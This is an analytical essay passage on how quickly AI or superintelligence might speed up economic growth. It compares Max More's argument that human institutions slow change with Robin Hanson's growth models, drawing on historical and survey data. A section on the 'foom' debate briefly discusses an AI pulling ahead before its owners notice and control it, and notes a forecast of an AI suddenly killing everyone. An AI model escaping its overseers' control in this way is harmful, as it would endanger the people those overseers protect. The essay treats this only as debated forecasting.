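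More's explanation of the boom is only partly right, though. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to information technology. Some of that came from computer makers becoming more efficient at production, which didn't require their customers to reorganise.

Electricity followed a similar course. Redesigning factories around it took decades, a delay that recent commentary on AI, such as *AI anxiety*, often cites. The economic historian Paul David described the process in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work. In the United States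 these gains appeared in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Many owners had waited because of sunk costs, since their old factories still worked.

More uses electricity as an example in his June 2025 essay "Putting Brakes on the Singularity". He keeps both of his doubts from 1998 and still expects superintelligences to work within the existing economy and produce a Surge. But he now gives more weight to psychology and culture, including distrust of new technology, and to differences between countries' regulations.

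Max More has changed his view of business software, or at least his emphasis. In 1998 he expected future versions of corporate planning software to help ordinary firms compete with a superintelligence. In 2025 he uses such systems as an example of delay. A shared customer database works well only if salespeople trust one another enough to share their leads. A superintelligence could write a better database in minutes, but the firm would still have to change how it rewards its salespeople.

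Computers and electric motors could not work out how to reorganise a factory. People had to learn that by trial and error, which accounted for much of the delay. A superintelligence might propose a good plan on the first day, though managers and workers would still have to accept it. The history of these technologies is therefore better evidence that friction exists than that it would last for decades.

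### How quickly people and firms have adopted AI

Individuals have taken up AI unusually fast. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that the internet had reached only about 20 percent after two years. By August 2025, their figure for AI had risen to about 55 percent. These findings fit Vinge's prediction about technology that is easy to install. But people already owned the phones and computers they needed, so the findings are poor evidence of how fast inventions that require new factories would spread.

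The effect on work was much smaller. In the August 2025 survey, workers used generative AI for about 6 percent of their working hours and reported time savings equal to about 1.6 percent of all hours worked. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Their answers concern much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so the survey is a better guide to how slowly firms respond than to how large the eventual effect will be.

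AI companies have moved much faster. Anthropic, for example, has rapidly automated research. Its staff know the tools well and have strong reasons to use them, which suggests that organisational inertia can shrink quickly under those conditions. Anthropic also reported rapid growth in annualised revenue, from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a case close to More's in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. While that gap lasts, firms will need people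 for many open-ended decisions, and the speed at which those people work will limit them. But the superintelligence in More's argument would presumably have closed the gap, so their case supports him more strongly on AI that falls short of superintelligence than on what would happen after it.

### Waiting for a drug trial

Medicine shows how much delay can remain after AI has sped up the research. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and says it took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug. On 9 September 2026 the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial regulators usually require before approval. Insilico reported that the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

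Part of that wait is biological. The disease usually damages the lungs over years, so researchers commonly follow patients for about a year to learn whether a drug slows it. Recruitment, paperwork and review take up much of the rest, and governments can shorten these when they want to. The United States authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19 in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and began manufacturing before they had the results.

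Even then, tens of thousands of volunteers had to take part, and researchers had to wait months for enough of them to catch the disease. A superintelligence that designed a perfect drug on its first day would face a similar wait, unless regulators came to trust its predictions enough to approve the drug without a trial.

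## How Robin Hanson's economic argument compares with More's

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 discussion, asked what would speed up or hold back the whole world economy, rather than what would delay a single product, as a drug trial does. He shared More's doubts about Vinge's timetable, but his reasons came from economic growth theory, which later led him to expect extremely fast growth.

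### Why a smarter mind might not mean faster growth

In his comment for the discussion, Hanson argued that intelligence becomes harder to improve because people make the easiest improvements first. He was criticising a picture he thought many people had in mind, in which an engineer works on making itself 1 percent smarter. In that picture, each success shortens the time needed for the next while the task stays equally hard, so the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. Hanson pointed out that schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and extra years of schooling eventually add less. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up. The engineers' design tasks had become harder too.

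Hanson also separated the size of an economy from its rate of growth. If smarter or faster thinking makes some kinds of work cheaper, output jumps once. For example, in an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, a 50 percent jump would equal about 14 years of ordinary growth, but growth would then return to its old rate.

Growth would stay high only if more jumps followed. If a gain of 50 percent led to one of 25 percent, then 12.5 percent and so on, output would grow to about 2.4 times its original size, as much as it would in about 29 years of ordinary growth. If researchers found another 50 percent gain every year, the result would be the explosion Hanson doubted. His point about one-time jumps therefore depends on his other claim, that improvements get harder.

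Hanson allowed that growth might speed up somewhat as the world economy got larger, but this had been happening for millennia and gave no reason to expect a sudden break from the historical trend. He also expected spurts of growth from uploads, copies of human minds running on computers, partly because making an upload would be much faster than raising a child. Uploads became the centre of his later work.

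### What explosive growth would require

Hanson had set out the theory a few months earlier in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He began by noting that making almost anything takes materials, energy, machines, trained people, access to customers and legal permission. A technology that greatly improves one of these usually improves the final product only a little, because the input that improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck. For example, computer hardware was getting cheaper very quickly, but training people who understood both computers and a particular business was not.

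Competition creates a second obstacle. Nobody holds long-term rights to most investment opportunities, so rivals race to be first and start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, which uses up the extra return. Microsoft had very profitable opportunities in 1998 because it dominated operating systems, but firms had earlier competed hard for that position in the hope of such profits. Growth therefore depends on the marginal project, the worst investment that anyone still thinks worth making. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects much better may not change the growth rate.

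Hanson put this into a small model with seven quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | The yearly rate at which people discount the future | 3% |
| *n* | Population growth | 1.4% |
| *g* | Growth in consumption per person | 2% |
| *a* | Risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer | 1 |
| *i* | The share of an investment's total return that the investor keeps | 50% |
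| *s* | The share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital | 34% |
| *A* | The total yearly return on the marginal project, after depreciation | 10% |

Investors want a return of *p* + *a*·*g*. The second term is there because people who expect to be much richer next year need a better reason to save now. What they receive is *i*·*A*, their share of the total return. Total growth equals the share saved multiplied by its return, so *g* + *n* = *s*·*A*. Together these give the return that the marginal project must offer:

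*A* = (*p* − *a*·*n*) / (*i* − *a*·*s*)

Growth per person is then *g* = *s*·*A* − *n*. With the other values fixed, small increases in saving eventually go with enormous increases in growth:

| Share saved (*s*) | Required return (*A*) | Growth per person (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

Hanson described these as two modes of growth. In the slow mode, human impatience keeps the rate of return low, and better technology mainly leads people to save more. In the fast mode, saving is already close to its limit, which is 50 percent here, so better technology raises returns and growth directly. But the last row is extremely demanding, because even the least attractive investment anyone makes would have to return $160 a year for every $100 put in.

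Two further conditions are that investments on balance benefit people other than the investors, and that population growth stays below about twice its 1995 rate. Hanson thought no existing technology had met all the conditions, and he asked anyone who thought a future technology would meet them to explain why in ordinary economic terms.

Hanson did think that many technologies together might make growth explosive. Using historical growth figures, he calculated that *s*/*i*, the share saved relative to its limit, was 13 percent in 1750, 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. If the trend continued, the ratio would approach 100 percent around 2150 and growth could become explosive. The forecast is fragile because the 1750 figure comes from only two countries and the trend has not continued. With roughly the recent rates of 3 percent for total growth and 0.9 percent for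 population growth, the same calculation gives 59 percent.

### The argument by email

In *Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson interpreted Vinge as saying that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years even though human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over a century without much effect on the rate of progress.

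Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's thinking to matter, but that within a few decades they would make up most of it. Hanson answered that even if total computing power set the pace of growth, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough to count as Vinge's singularity. That would still be growth of 41 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate.

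Finney also predicted that laboratories would produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead while others held back, a strain he called "social shear". Hanson replied that "this is the way economic growth has been for a long time" and that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

Hanson came closest to More's argument about friction when he considered how slowly the economy absorbed new ideas. He thought this was already one reason the economy didn't grow faster. If so, many more new ideas would do little for growth unless people also found ways to use them sooner. More, by contrast, expected friction to slow the effects of a superintelligence once it arrived.

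When Hanson gave up on the debate, he complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". The complaint was largely fair. In the message Hanson was answering, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, ahead of no singularity at all, but he offered the ranking as a bet and gave no argument for it.

Two days later Hanson turned to an argument of Yudkowsky's, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In Yudkowsky's scenario, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Once computers do the research, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and so on to infinity. Hanson doubted that doubling the number of researchers would halve the time, and asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky said he had meant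 the scenario only as an illustration.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb later found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This strongly supports Hanson's claim that the design work gets harder, but it does not show what would happen if the number of researchers could grow as quickly as the supply of chips.

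### Machines as workers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from around the same time, Hanson identified machines that could do people's jobs as a technology that might satisfy his conditions for fast growth. Unlike a better battery, such machines would affect almost every industry, and firms could make more of them whenever they needed workers.

The model gives each input a weight, which measures how much output rises when that input does. Labour has a weight of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02, and all other capital 0.5. Population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. While only people can do human jobs, the economy's growth rate in percent is

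(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

Once machines can do those jobs, the weight of labour moves to computers, and population growth drops out:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people keep some jobs, with a weight of 0.05, it doubles every 27 months. If the weights of all the inputs are a fifth higher, it doubles in less than six months.

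Hanson considered these estimates conservative because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate, however fast the economy grows. But he also assumed that firms can make new machines instantly and use them at once, so the model leaves out construction, testing and reorganisation, where More expected much of the delay. The 45 percent is an estimate of growth after those delays are over, and gives little indication of how long they would last.

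Hanson argued that such a forecast was less strange than it looked, because his separate projection from historical trends gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one or two years. He warned that the uncertainty was large. That date has passed, and the world economy is still growing by about 3 percent a year.

### From farming to robots

Hanson developed the historical argument in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and that the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Farming therefore sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and industry by a further factor of about 60. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three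 weeks and three months. Hanson gives a range of a week to a month, which does not match his own figures.

Two past jumps, the farming and industrial revolutions, are weak evidence for a third, and Hanson was less sure of one than his published essay suggests. At the start of the essay he expects a more dramatic change than those two, but he wrote on his blog that his last draft had said only that another "may" follow, and that it might be "just as dramatic".

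Hanson's essay gives a better reason to take the possibility seriously. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap machine labour would affect nearly everything. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, and Hanson put manufacturing at less than a tenth of American output. Factories could turn out machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. He thought this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. Those workers would also become cheaper as computers did, and wider use would speed up improvements in computers.

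In Hanson's forecast, the economy could speed up before anyone built a machine smarter than a person. He expected the first capable machines to be emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains. More's doubts about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence therefore do little to weaken this forecast.

### The debate with Yudkowsky and Hanson's later views

Later in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog they both wrote for. They disagreed about whether one AI could "foom", or grow suddenly from a tiny part of the world economy into something more powerful than all the rest. Hanson thought useful innovations would spread to competitors before any one project got so far ahead.

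Hanson restated his position in *AI risk again* (2023). He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition some time in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and the economy might then double every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause. To support this growth rate, he pointed out that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months.

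Hanson's estimates differ enormously in how fast they would make the economy grow:

| Case | Doubling time | Size of the economy after one year |
|---|---|---|
| The industrial era, by Hanson's figure | 15 years | 1.05 times |
| Machine workers, with some jobs still human | 27 months | 1.4 times |
| Machine workers in every job | 18 months | 1.6 times |
| A jump as large as the industrial revolution | 3 months | 16 times |
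| A jump as large as the farming revolution | 3 weeks | More than 100,000 times |

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the 2023 post, quotes Hanson's objections to a foom. The AI project would have to stop others from using its key innovation, and the AI would have to manage its own enormous growth. The reply answers that a superintelligence could build its own economy and would find coordination easy. Hanson objected in the comments that this assumes the conclusion. An AI becomes superintelligent only after it has pulled ahead, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another commenter responded that companies often do not know what their models can do, even after releasing them. This answer is stronger because it applies before the AI becomes superintelligent.

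The reply also questions whether past growth can predict such an event. It argues that people would judge whether a huge nuclear bomb could cause human extinction by working out what the bomb does, not from the pace of earlier economic transitions. Hanson answered that his critic offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky doubts that the change will show up in economic growth. In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay near 5 percent until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

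Hanson has usually expected human-level AI to take much longer than More or Yudkowsky does. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put it at least a century away. A later interview outline, which appears with The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, gives 60 to 90 years but also mentions a possible pause in innovation lasting several centuries. According to the outline, computing power has grown exponentially while automation has grown steadily, and chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to what AI will do in the economy. On that view, even the mathematical proofs of 2026 are weak evidence of when machines will take over most work.

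In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu still associated Hanson with very long timelines. They noted that AI had automated only a very small part of the economy, and that extending this trend, as they said Hanson liked to do, would put full automation centuries away. They disagreed with the method and expected full automation in about 30 years. A steady trend is least reliable as a guide if machines are close to being able to do many jobs at once, a possibility Hanson himself described in 2008. He compared human tasks to land and machine ability to a rising sea, which may creep up a slope for decades and then flood a wide plateau.

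### Where Hanson and More part

Hanson and More both expect change to spread through a whole economy. More argues that a superintelligence has to work with companies and people, while Hanson argues that a breakthrough depends on many other inputs and that rivals soon copy it. The wiki page *Industrial Revolution* quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of Hanson's view, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and no single moment marks the change. That summary conveys the breadth Hanson expects but makes the transition sound slower than the decade he forecast in 2023.

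Hanson and More disagree most about what happens to slow institutions. In More's view, a superintelligence would mostly have to keep to their pace. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson predicted that organisations would put fast machine minds in charge and that slow human committees and regulators would lose influence. Firms would also produce more goods locally instead of waiting for long-distance transport. Competition would thus remove much of the friction in More's argument. This is plausible for a manager whose firm is losing customers, but less so for a drug regulator, which has no competitor in its own country. Hanson does not explain how legal requirements would disappear.

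More and Hanson therefore forecast different patterns of change. More's best guess in 2002 was that the posthuman transition would come around the middle of this century, with friction slowing change throughout. Hanson generally expects a longer wait, followed by much faster growth than anyone has experienced.

How fast output grows depends partly on how well machines can make up for the tasks they cannot do. Hanson's model sets this elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1, so output has no fixed ceiling. If σ is 0.5, there is a ceiling, as there was for the AI lab with too few experiments. Unlimited machine work on half of an economy's equally important tasks would then only double output. Output would rise fivefold if machines did 80 percent of the tasks, and twentyfold if they did 95 percent.

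Charles Jones makes this argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He calls the remaining tasks "weak links" and argues that AI has to take over the vast majority of them before economic growth accelerates. His argument develops Hanson's point about bottlenecks and supports More's expectation of delay, but it does not rule out very fast growth once few weak links remain.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas say they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. They cite higher forecasts from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10 to 15 percent), and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner (30 percent or more). Moll and Imas's forecast fits More's view that better AI will not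 transform the economy at once. It does not contradict Hanson's, since they make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100.
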